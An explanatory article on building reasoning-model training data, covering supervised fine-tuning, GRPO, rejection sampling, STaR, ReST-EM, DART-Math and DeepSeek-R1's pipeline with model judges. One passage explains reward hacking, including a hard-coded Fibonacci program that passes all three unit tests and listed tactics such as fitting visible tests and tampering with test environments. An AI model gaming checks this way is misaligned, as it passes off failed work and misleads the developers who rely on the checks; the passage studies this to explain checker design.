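# Rejection Sampling, Mixed Supervised and Reinforcement Training, and Model Judges in Building Reasoning Data

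## Background: two ways to train a model and two ways to check its answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. The working and the answer together make up a trace. Developers build such models by training an existing language model further, usually with a combination of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own sampled responses and makes those with higher reward more likely. Each method can help with the other. For example, developers can collect an RL-trained model's correct solutions to hard problems and use them as examples for the next round of fine-tuning.

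Both methods need a way to separate good responses from bad ones. A short program can check the answer to a sum, but developers mostly use another language model to judge an essay or a piece of advice, and that model's mistakes then pass into the training.

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a small example of a trace. The question asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The response lists the eight primes from 2 to 19, adds them one at a time with running totals of 5, 10, 17, 28, 41 and 58, and ends with 77 in a marked box. In many models, a pair of tags marks off the working so that software can separate it from the answer. On harder problems, the working can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes one at a time. Traces also occur outside mathematics. Lambert prints one for a short poem about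 a goldfish, where the working goes through possible settings, verbs for the fish's movement and the number of stanzas before the poem begins.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and both training methods change this probability.

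In SFT the developer supplies pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Training then minimises a loss, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$ under a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss falls as the tokens of the example response become more likely, whether or not the response is correct. If an example trace counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, training pushes the model towards 78.

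SFT is therefore only as good as its examples, which are expensive. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) points out that SFT needs the question, the reasoning and the answer, while RL with checkable answers needs only the question and the answer. Jiang and colleagues add that the model continues text from the examples during training but continues its own text in use, so later errors can compound once an early step departs from anything in the examples.

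RL replaces the loss with a reward to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

The important change, shown under the expectation sign, is that the response $y$ now comes from the model itself. The score $r$ is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lambert describes the training as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to several questions and taking steps towards the correct ones. Nobody has to write a solution, and the model can reach 77 by a route that appears in no example.

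The two methods are formally similar. Jiang and colleagues compare their gradients (the directions in which training moves the parameters). The SFT gradient for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the RL gradient is the same quantity multiplied by the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, RL therefore updates on correct samples as SFT would and ignores wrong ones. Rejection sampling uses this overlap. It samples several responses to a prompt and keeps only those that pass a check, so fine-tuning on the kept responses combines RL's source of data with SFT's loss. Current RL algorithms also lower the probability of wrong responses.

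### The GRPO advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm of this kind. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ responses, and a checker gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

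Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely. To limit each step, the method caps how much the change in a response's probability can add to the objective, and usually penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the model answers the question about primes eight times and only one response reaches 77. One reward is 1 and the other seven are 0, so the mean is 0.125. The squared deviations from the mean add up to $0.875^2 + 7 \times 0.125^2 = 0.875$. Dividing by seven, one less than the group size, gives a variance of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.354. The correct response therefore has an advantage of $0.875 / 0.354 \approx 2.47$, each wrong one has $-0.125 / 0.354 \approx -0.35$, and the eight advantages sum to zero.

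Published definitions differ in whether the standard deviation divides by $G-1$ or $G$. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ as above. PyTorch, the software library used in Lambert's example code, also does this by default. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide by $G$, which would change the advantage of 2.47 to 2.65. The choice rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it hardly matters in practice.

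With the sample standard deviation, groups of eight come out as follows.

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

In the first and last rows every reward equals the mean, so the group changes nothing. If the pass rate, the share of the model's sampled responses to a prompt that are correct, is $p$, then a group of $G$ responses is all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, this happens to fewer than 1% of groups at a pass rate of 50% and to about two thirds of them at a pass rate of 5%.

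Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one prompt points from the average wrong response towards the average correct one, with a strength proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is therefore strongest when half the responses are correct. When only one in eight is correct, the update is still about two thirds as strong, but its entire positive part comes from that one response.

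Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues dropped the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO because dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. Lambert notes that dropping it has a drawback, because a question with one success in eight attempts may be among the hardest in the set, and that success is valuable to learn from.

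Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a muddled or mistaken step in a trace that still ends at 77 gets the same 2.47 as the step that led to that answer.

The table also suggests a limit on RL. A problem with a pass rate of exactly zero never produces a mixed group, so the model learns nothing directly from it, however many samples the developer draws. This raises the question of whether RL only makes existing solutions likelier. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In some studies, the original model catches up with the RL-trained one when given enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that RL mostly concentrates abilities already present. In another study, the model produced solutions after RL that the original model did not. The review also cites later experiments that may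 reconcile these findings, in which RL extended what a model could solve only where earlier fine-tuning had taught it the component skills.

### Three kinds of checker

In practice, there are three kinds of checker: a program that follows rules, a language model with the correct answer in its prompt, and a language model without the correct answer.

A rule-based verifier suits the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" It extracts the boxed number from the model's response and compares it with the reference answer, 77. For code, the rules are usually unit tests, which run the submitted program on known inputs. In Lambert's example, the task is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests call it with 0, 1 and 10.

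Now suppose the question is "Why does ice float on water?" and the reference answer is "Ice is less dense than liquid water." A response might explain that water expands as it freezes, so the same volume weighs less. This is correct, but string matching would reject it because it shares almost no words with the reference. For questions like this, developers use a reference-based judge, a language model that receives the question $q$, the reference answer $r$ and the candidate answer $c$. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the judge's verdict as $v = \mathrm{LLM}(q, r, c)$. Ideally, the judge only compares the two answers, without using its own knowledge of physics to override the reference.

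A reference-free judge has only the question and the response, though developers often add a rubric, a list of scoring criteria. Lambert's prompt "Explain the concept of opportunity cost in economics" suits this kind of judge because it has no single correct answer, and a grader has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness.

Judges with and without a reference are both used on tasks that have a right answer and on tasks that don't. Developers use reference-free judges when a right answer exists but nobody has recorded it. *From Text to Voice* (2026) gives this reason for testing them on tool calls, the structured commands that a model sends to other software. The judge then has to work out the right answer or guess. A writing task can also come with a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) puts a model response in the judge's prompt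 and instructs the judge to pick whichever of two candidates is closer to it. This kind of reference is an example of good work, and a different response could be just as good.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. A false negative is a correct response that the checker rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, illustrates false negatives with a string-matching program that rejects "0.5" because its reference answer is "1/2".

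These definitions depend on what the developer counts as "correct". A trace that reaches the correct answer, 77, through faulty reasoning is a true positive if the developer cares only about the final answer, but Gupta and Joshi observe that it is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning.

The share of accepted responses that are wrong depends heavily on the pass rate, so it differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that a checker accepts. Suppose a checker has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Given 1,000 responses to a hard problem with a pass rate of 10%, it keeps 90 of the 100 correct responses and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so a third of what it keeps is wrong. Given 1,000 responses to an easy problem with a pass rate of 90%, it keeps 810 correct responses and 5 wrong ones, so under 1% of what it keeps is wrong.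 A given error rate therefore contaminates the collection most on hard problems, which are the ones developers most want examples of.

In RL, the checker's errors affect training through the advantage. In the earlier example, one response in a group of eight is correct. If the checker rejects that response, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from it. If the checker accepts both the correct response and a wrong one, the correct response's advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.62, and the wrong response also gets 1.62.

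Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the average effect when errors strike at random. Write $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate. A wrong response then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

With error rates of 10% and 20%, the gap $J$ is 0.7. As long as $J$ is positive, the average update still moves the model in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

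Real checkers rarely err at random. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematics verifiers, reports that rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers, while model-based ones are more accurate on a fixed set of responses but easier to exploit during training. This is a fair rule of thumb for mathematics but not for code, where unit tests also follow fixed rules yet tend to err by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who built it.

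When a grader's errors depend on some feature of the response, they can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task well. For example, a program that returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for everything else passes all three of the Fibonacci tests. The first time a model samples such a program, the result is an ordinary false positive. But the reward makes similar programs more likely, so later groups contain more of them, and exploiting the flaw can come to dominate the model's behavior. This doesn't require any intent on the model's part. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several mechanisms of reward hacking, including exploiting a learned reward model, fitting the visible test cases, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting unmeasured qualities.

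Lambert considers models trained with rule-based rewards robust to this problem in mathematics and code, and says this is why most developers there do without a learned reward model. Gupta and Joshi are less confident, and their survey includes deterministic checkers that models learned to game. The risk is also greater in RL than in a single round of rejection sampling. Rejection sampling filters a fixed batch once, so it admits a fixed number of bad traces, whereas RL keeps sampling against the same checker and reinforces whatever passes.

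### Why developers alternate the two

RL can discover solutions that nobody has written down, because the reward for a correct answer does not depend on how the model reached it. For the same reason, RL leaves the form of the trace largely uncontrolled. Hu and colleagues list slow training, unstructured formats and language mixing among the problems of using RL alone. Fine-tuning controls form directly, since the developer chooses the text. Many developers therefore begin with a cold start, a small first round of SFT that teaches the model a readable format and some basic reasoning patterns, so that RL can find its first correct answers more easily. After a period of RL, they take a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), sample many responses from it and keep those that pass their checks. They use these responses in another round of SFT, often together with examples of writing, question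 answering and other skills that RL on mathematics and code does not teach. More RL can follow. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made this pipeline the standard reference. However, fine-tuning can weaken a model on unfamiliar tasks, and in the studies that Hu and colleagues review, later RL only partly reversed this.

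## STaR and its successors: training a model on its own correct answers

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers predates alternating that fine-tuning with RL. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had thousands of questions with reference answers but almost no written solutions, so in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) they built a loop in which the model writes the solutions. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round has five steps.

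1. The researchers put about ten worked examples in front of every question, and the model writes a trace in the same style.
2. A program compares the answer with the reference answer and keeps the trace if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers mark the correct answer in the prompt and ask for the reasoning again. They keep the new trace if it ends at that answer. They call this step rationalization.
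4. They delete the hint from the training example, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
5. They fine-tune the original GPT-J on both groups of traces, then return to step 1 with the new model, until accuracy stops rising.

One of the hinted examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the reasoning that follows is that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checkout. Without such hints, the loop eventually stalls because questions the model never solves never enter the training set.

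On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J trained with STaR scored 72.5%. The same model scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. The hints added 3.7 points to STaR's score. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the hints made little difference (10.7% with them, 10.1% without), perhaps because they produced usable traces for only 0.5% of the training questions.

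STaR's filter checks only the answer, so a random guess on a five-choice question passes a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that some accepted traces merely restated the question as if that were an argument. They also needed to start with a model that already had some ability, since the method failed with the older GPT-2 even on addition.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM

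Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, replaced the loop with a single pass and many more samples, a method they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 traces per question and threw out those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation. From the rest they kept one trace for each distinct list of equations, counting 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different. They added these traces to the human solutions and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the mixture.

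Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model but did not rise for the 33-billion-parameter one. The larger model produced more correct traces per question (89 against 53) but fewer distinct ones (2.8 against 5.3). Keeping the duplicates gave similar accuracy but took much more training time. Both results suggest that the variety of traces matters more than their number. Pooling traces from several models, which raised the smallest model's accuracy to 49.3%, suggests the same.

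In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) returned to training in repeated rounds, but without human-written solutions. Their method, ReST-EM, drew 32 samples for each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 for each of 2,342 coding problems from APPS, then kept at most ten correct samples per problem. Like STaR, it started each round's training from the original model, which here was Google's PaLM 2.

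Test accuracy on MATH rose by about 6 points for both a smaller and a larger PaLM 2 model. The larger one reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples, so drawing new samples from the improved model helped. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy even as training accuracy kept rising, which Singh and colleagues attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems. They also found that the model's own solutions made better training data than human-written ones, using one solution per question for about 5,000 questions. Current models have long since passed these scores.

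The two teams disagree about hints. Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing hints with sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. This produced worse models, because more traces reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues found that hints substantially increased the same fault, and chose to sample at a temperature of 0.7 instead. PaLM 2 was a much stronger model than GPT-J, which may be why random sampling worked better with it, but neither team tested both models.

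### What the method optimises

Take one prompt $x$ and let $C$ be the set of traces that count as correct. The pass rate is then $p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, differentiate its logarithm:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y \in C} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, y \in C\right].$$

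The middle step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. The fraction $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/p$ is the probability of drawing the trace $y$ given that the draw is correct, so the last expression is the average SFT gradient over accepted samples. So, on average, the first fine-tuning step on a model's own accepted samples follows the gradient of the log pass rate.

RL with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones follows $\nabla_\theta p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. This equals $p \,\nabla_\theta \log p$, so it has the same direction as the first step of fine-tuning on correct traces, $\nabla_\theta \log p$, which is longer by a factor of $1/p$. Leaving out wrong traces doesn't change the expected direction of this first step. Because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over all traces, its average over wrong traces points exactly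 opposite to its average over correct ones, and including wrong traces mainly reduces noise.

The factor does matter when many prompts share the same parameters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each method as a weight on $\nabla_\theta p$. With a finite number of samples, the weight on a hard prompt is smaller than $1/p$ because some batches contain no correct trace.

| Update for one prompt | Weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ | Pass rate 0.1 | Pass rate 0.9 |
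|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Average over correct samples, four drawn | $(1-(1-p)^4)/p$ | 3.44 | 1.11 |
| Average over correct samples, no limit | $1/p$ | 10 | 1.11 |

Rejection sampling favours hard prompts when the developer first averages the correct traces within each prompt, as the last two rows assume. Most pipelines instead pool all the accepted traces into one dataset, where a prompt with pass rate $p$ supplies traces in proportion to $p$. This cancels the $1/p$ factor and leaves the plain policy gradient. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues described STaR as an approximation to this gradient.

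Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one weighting, since all of them would lead to the same result for a model able to solve every prompt. Models in training can rarely do that. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* based an RL algorithm on the logarithm and used it to train two Qwen3 models on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. The algorithm matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks, and its models kept more of their ability to solve a problem when given many attempts.

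### The expectation-maximisation reading

The derivation covers only the first step, because after that the model has changed but the samples still come from the old model. Singh and colleagues explain the rest of the round as expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting models with an unobserved variable. Here the unobserved variable is the trace, and the observation is that the answer was correct.

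The expectation step holds the old model fixed and asks which traces it produces when it is correct. This distribution is $q(y) = \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)/p_{\text{old}}$ for correct traces and zero for the others, and rejection sampling draws from exactly this. The maximisation step fits the model to $q$ by ordinary SFT. The fit helps because, for any parameters,

$$\log p_\theta \;\ge\; \sum_{y \in C} q(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)},$$

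and the two sides are equal at the old parameters. SFT raises the right-hand side, so it lifts a floor under the log pass rate.

Suppose a model solves a problem by one route 6% of the time, by another 4% of the time, and otherwise fails. Then $q$ assigns the routes probabilities of 60% and 40%. A perfect fit would raise the pass rate from 10% to 100% and leave the ratio between the routes unchanged. In practice the fit is imperfect because the samples are few and the prompts share parameters. The guarantee also doesn't cover new problems, which is how APPS test accuracy could fall.

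### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

The table gives the expected counts from drawing four samples for each of 500 easy prompts with a pass rate of 0.9 and 500 hard prompts with a pass rate of 0.1. The first counts are for a perfect checker, and the second are for one that accepts 95% of correct traces and 5% of wrong ones.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 2,000 | 2,000 |
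| Correct traces | 1,800 | 200 |
| Prompts with at least one correct trace | 500 | 172 |
| Correct traces that the imperfect checker accepts | 1,710 | 190 |
| Wrong traces that the imperfect checker accepts | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong share of accepted traces | 0.6% | 32% |

With the perfect checker, hard prompts make up half the prompts but supply only a tenth of the traces kept for fine-tuning. Only 34% of hard prompts produce a correct trace. Capping the number of traces kept per prompt, as ReST-EM does, helps a little. A cap of one would raise the hard prompts' share to about 26%, but it would discard two thirds of the kept traces and still leave 328 hard prompts with no correct trace.

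*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used synthetic dataset. Its rejection-sampled part contained no new trace for 51.1% of the hardest MATH training problems, and that difficulty level made up only 10.5% of the samples. The paper's method corrects this by continuing to sample where the model fails. One version, Uniform, samples until every prompt has the same number of correct traces (40 in the paper's dataset). The other, Prop2Diff, sets each prompt's target in proportion to its failure rate, up to 192 traces for the hardest. In the example above, Prop2Diff would collect nine hard traces for every easy one, reversing the original ratio.

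Uniform samples answers to each problem until a fixed number are correct. Davis and Recht show that this gives an unbiased gradient of the log pass rate, so Uniform restores the $1/p$ weight that pooling cancels. This holds strictly only when a model trains on its own samples, but Tong and colleagues used one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to write traces for several others.

The comparison used datasets of about 590,000 examples each. Over six benchmarks, Llama3-8B averaged 35.2% after ordinary rejection sampling, 38.7% with Uniform and 39.7% with Prop2Diff. The gain shrank to about one point on two stronger models, DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama3-70B, for which the supply of new questions may have been the tighter limit. Adding only one correct trace for each hard prompt, which would have taken less compute, didn't noticeably help on MATH.

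This method requires much more sampling. Getting two correct traces for every prompt in the example would take about 11,000 samples instead of 4,000, and nine tenths of them would go to the hard prompts. For Prop2Diff, Tong and colleagues needed more than 15 million samples to meet the target on 90% of prompts. They kept going until they passed 95%, which brought the total to about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. They suspect that stopping at 85% or 90% would have worked nearly as well. Other developers can reuse the dataset instead of repeating the sampling.

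### What an imperfect checker adds

As in the earlier example of an imperfect checker, the errors fall mostly on hard prompts, which account for 90 of the 100 wrong traces in the table. Overall, 5% of the accepted traces are wrong, but this rises to about 16% if the developer balances the set by sampling until each prompt has two accepted traces.

Repeated rounds can fix this if the errors are random. Each pass through the checker multiplies the odds that a trace is correct by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If fine-tuning reproduced the accepted mixture exactly, the pass rate on a hard prompt would rise from 10% to 68% after one round and to 98% after two.

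Suppose instead that the wrong traces that pass all share a flaw the checker always misses. The pass rate again reaches 68% in the first round. In the second round, every flawed trace passes again, but the checker still rejects one correct trace in twenty, so the pass rate slips to 67% and keeps falling. For a self-training loop, whether a checker repeats the same mistakes is therefore more informative than its overall error rate.

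### Comparisons with GRPO

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested RAFT, a version of rejection sampling that draws new samples from the current model at every iteration and trains only on the correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems. RAFT averaged 52.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. With GRPO-style limits on each update and a correction for slightly outdated samples, RAFT's average rose to 56.1%.

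RAFT learned faster at first, but its outputs quickly became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues also found that GRPO's advantage over a plain policy gradient came mostly from discarding prompts whose samples were all wrong. Rejection sampling discards those prompts too, which helps explain the close result.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found a much larger gap when samples were drawn only once. The paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a counting puzzle with whole-number answers, using at most 100 prompts per training set. With a mixed set of prompts and equal numbers of samples, the model went from 67.3% to 78.8% with GRPO and to 69.6% with rejection sampling. Across three prompt sets, the gap ranged from 8 to 11 points. Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, where rejection sampling gained almost nothing.

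One possible reason is that few of the accepted traces came from hard prompts. These were 34 of the 100 prompts in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 traces, and there was no cap per prompt. The original model could produce correct solutions, as it solved 98% of a sample of test problems when given 64 attempts at each. Chaudhry did not test a set of traces balanced by difficulty, so part of the gap may come from this particular recipe. Three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 of 10.9 points on one prompt set, although rerunning an evaluation on another machine could shift scores by as much as 2.3 points.

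Training on fresh samples may matter more than training on wrong ones. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on correct traces from a larger model, and it averaged 36.8% on four mathematics benchmarks. Their own method, which can also learn from wrong traces, reached 38.3% when trained on a fixed collection of traces and 41.8% when trained on fresh samples from the model itself. Two recent methods related to GRPO scored between 41% and 42%. The fixed collection also included some of the small model's own early samples, so the 1.5-point gain over fine-tuning can't be credited to wrong traces alone.

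Developers can also use the two methods for different jobs. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model that writes out its reasoning. Its developers first trained a separate specialist with GRPO for each domain, then fine-tuned a single model on verified traces collected from the specialists. According to the report, GRPO makes poor use of rare correct traces, whereas collected traces can be kept for repeated training. DeepSeek-R1's developers had already collected traces from an RL checkpoint in this way on a far larger scale.

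## DeepSeek-R1: how 800,000 training examples were made

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 along with a preprint on its training. That September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a supplement containing the prompts, data counts and costs. The central step was rejection sampling, in which DeepSeek sampled solutions from a model partway through its training and kept the correct ones. It then added general examples and fine-tuned a fresh model on the mixture.

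The pipeline produced five models, all built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. DeepSeek had already made a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base, and the R1 pipeline used V3 to write, edit and judge training data.

| Model | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | RL on reasoning problems, 10,400 steps |
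| Dev1 | V3-Base | SFT on thousands of cold-start examples |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning problems |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning and general prompts, 1,700 steps |

According to the *Nature* supplement, both rounds of fine-tuning started from V3-Base, although some surveys describe Dev3 as a continuation of Dev2. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of R1's reasoning, also notes that the second round restarted from the base model. Dev2 therefore influenced Dev3 only through the text it generated. STaR and ReST-EM also restarted from the original model, but they had no RL stage before the sampling.

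### R1-Zero and the cold start

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, without fine-tuning it first. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded correct answers and the use of tags around the reasoning, weighting the two equally. It compared mathematical answers with a reference answer and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

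R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that accuracy and response length both jumped at that point.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used the model as a source of training examples rather than as the finished product. To build the cold-start data, it gathered thousands of reasoning prompts, sampled several traces for each from R1-Zero, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. It checked mathematical answers with SymPy, an algebra library that can recognize when two differently written expressions are equal. V3 then rewrote these traces in a more natural style, following examples from human annotators, who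 also checked the results.

Code needed more preparation because contest websites don't publish their full test cases. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs, including very large ones that would make slow solutions exceed the time limit. DeepSeek then used past contest submissions to check the tests. It first reduced false negatives by removing invalid tests, which were those that known-correct programs failed. It then selected remaining tests that caught known-wrong programs, which reduces false positives.

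DeepSeek says only that the cold-start set contained "thousands" of examples, far fewer than the 800,000 that came later. Marjanović and colleagues call it a large collection in their main text, though a footnote repeats DeepSeek's figure.

Fine-tuning V3-Base on the cold-start set produced Dev1, and a round of RL much like R1-Zero's turned Dev1 into Dev2. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language and set an unusually loose limit on each update. GRPO compares a response's probability under the current model with its probability when the model sampled it. If $w$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ is the advantage, the response contributes

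$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" forces $w$ into the given range. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so the range runs from −9 to 11. A ratio of probabilities is never negative, so the lower bound has no effect. The upper bound matters only for responses with a positive advantage, and only once their probability has risen elevenfold. According to the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper, a lower value removed the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability.

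### Collecting correct traces from Dev2

As the RL run neared convergence, DeepSeek assembled a large set of reasoning prompts, sampled several responses to each from Dev2 and kept only the correct ones. It also dropped responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples.

The supplement prints one of the traces that passed. The problem defines $S_n$ as the smallest possible value of

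$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2},$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are positive numbers that add up to 17. It asks for the one $n$ that makes $S_n$ a whole number. The trace begins by picturing each term as the long side of a right-angled triangle, gets stuck on how to choose the horizontal distances, and switches to calculus. This gives $S_n=\sqrt{n^4+289}$. The next line objects that this "seems too simplified", and the trace goes back over five earlier steps before continuing. Writing $m$ for $S_n$, it factors $289=(m-n^2)(m+n^2)$, finds $n=12$, and confirms that $S_{12}$ is 145.

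A rule-based verifier checks only the final answer, 12. Because that answer is right, the abandoned start and the second look at the calculation also enter the training data, whether or not they helped. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, makes a similar point about R1-Zero's RL in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. He doubts that such training teaches a model anything about the process of reasoning, because it also rewards the tangents and dead ends in a correct response.

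DeepSeek tried using a process reward model, which is trained to score the intermediate steps of a solution. DeepSeek found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness. It also reports that a learned step grader inevitably leads to reward hacking. For RL on reasoning, it therefore kept to rules that check the outcome.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a judge with the answer in hand

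The reasoning problems in the RL stages all had answers that a rule could check. When collecting the training examples, DeepSeek added some questions that V3 checked instead. V3 was given the question, the reference answer and Dev2's response each time, so it acted as a reference-based judge and could compare the two answers without having to work out the correct one itself.

The reference answers matter because V3 was much weaker at reasoning than the model it graded, scoring 39.2% on AIME 2024 compared with 74.0% for Dev2. Without them, V3 would often have had to grade solutions to problems it could not solve itself. Comparing a response with a known answer is usually easier, so a weaker model can be a useful judge here.

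DeepSeek's example prompt tells V3 that it is an assistant for evaluating reasoning problems and offers two verdicts:

- **Correct** means that the response fully agrees with the reference answer in its reasoning and its conclusion, and addresses the question without errors or omissions.
- **Incorrect** means that the response has major errors in a key step or in the conclusion, or misses the core of the question.

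V3 first writes an analysis and then gives its verdict, in a structured format that a program can read.

These definitions don't cover a response that reaches the right conclusion but makes a small mistake in its working. Such a response has an error but not a major one, so V3 has to choose between two definitions that don't fit. The standard for "correct" also covers the reasoning, but a reference answer may be a single phrase with no reasoning to compare. V3 would then have to judge the steps without a reference or ignore them. DeepSeek doesn't report which V3 did, how many of the 600,000 examples it judged, or how often its verdicts were wrong.

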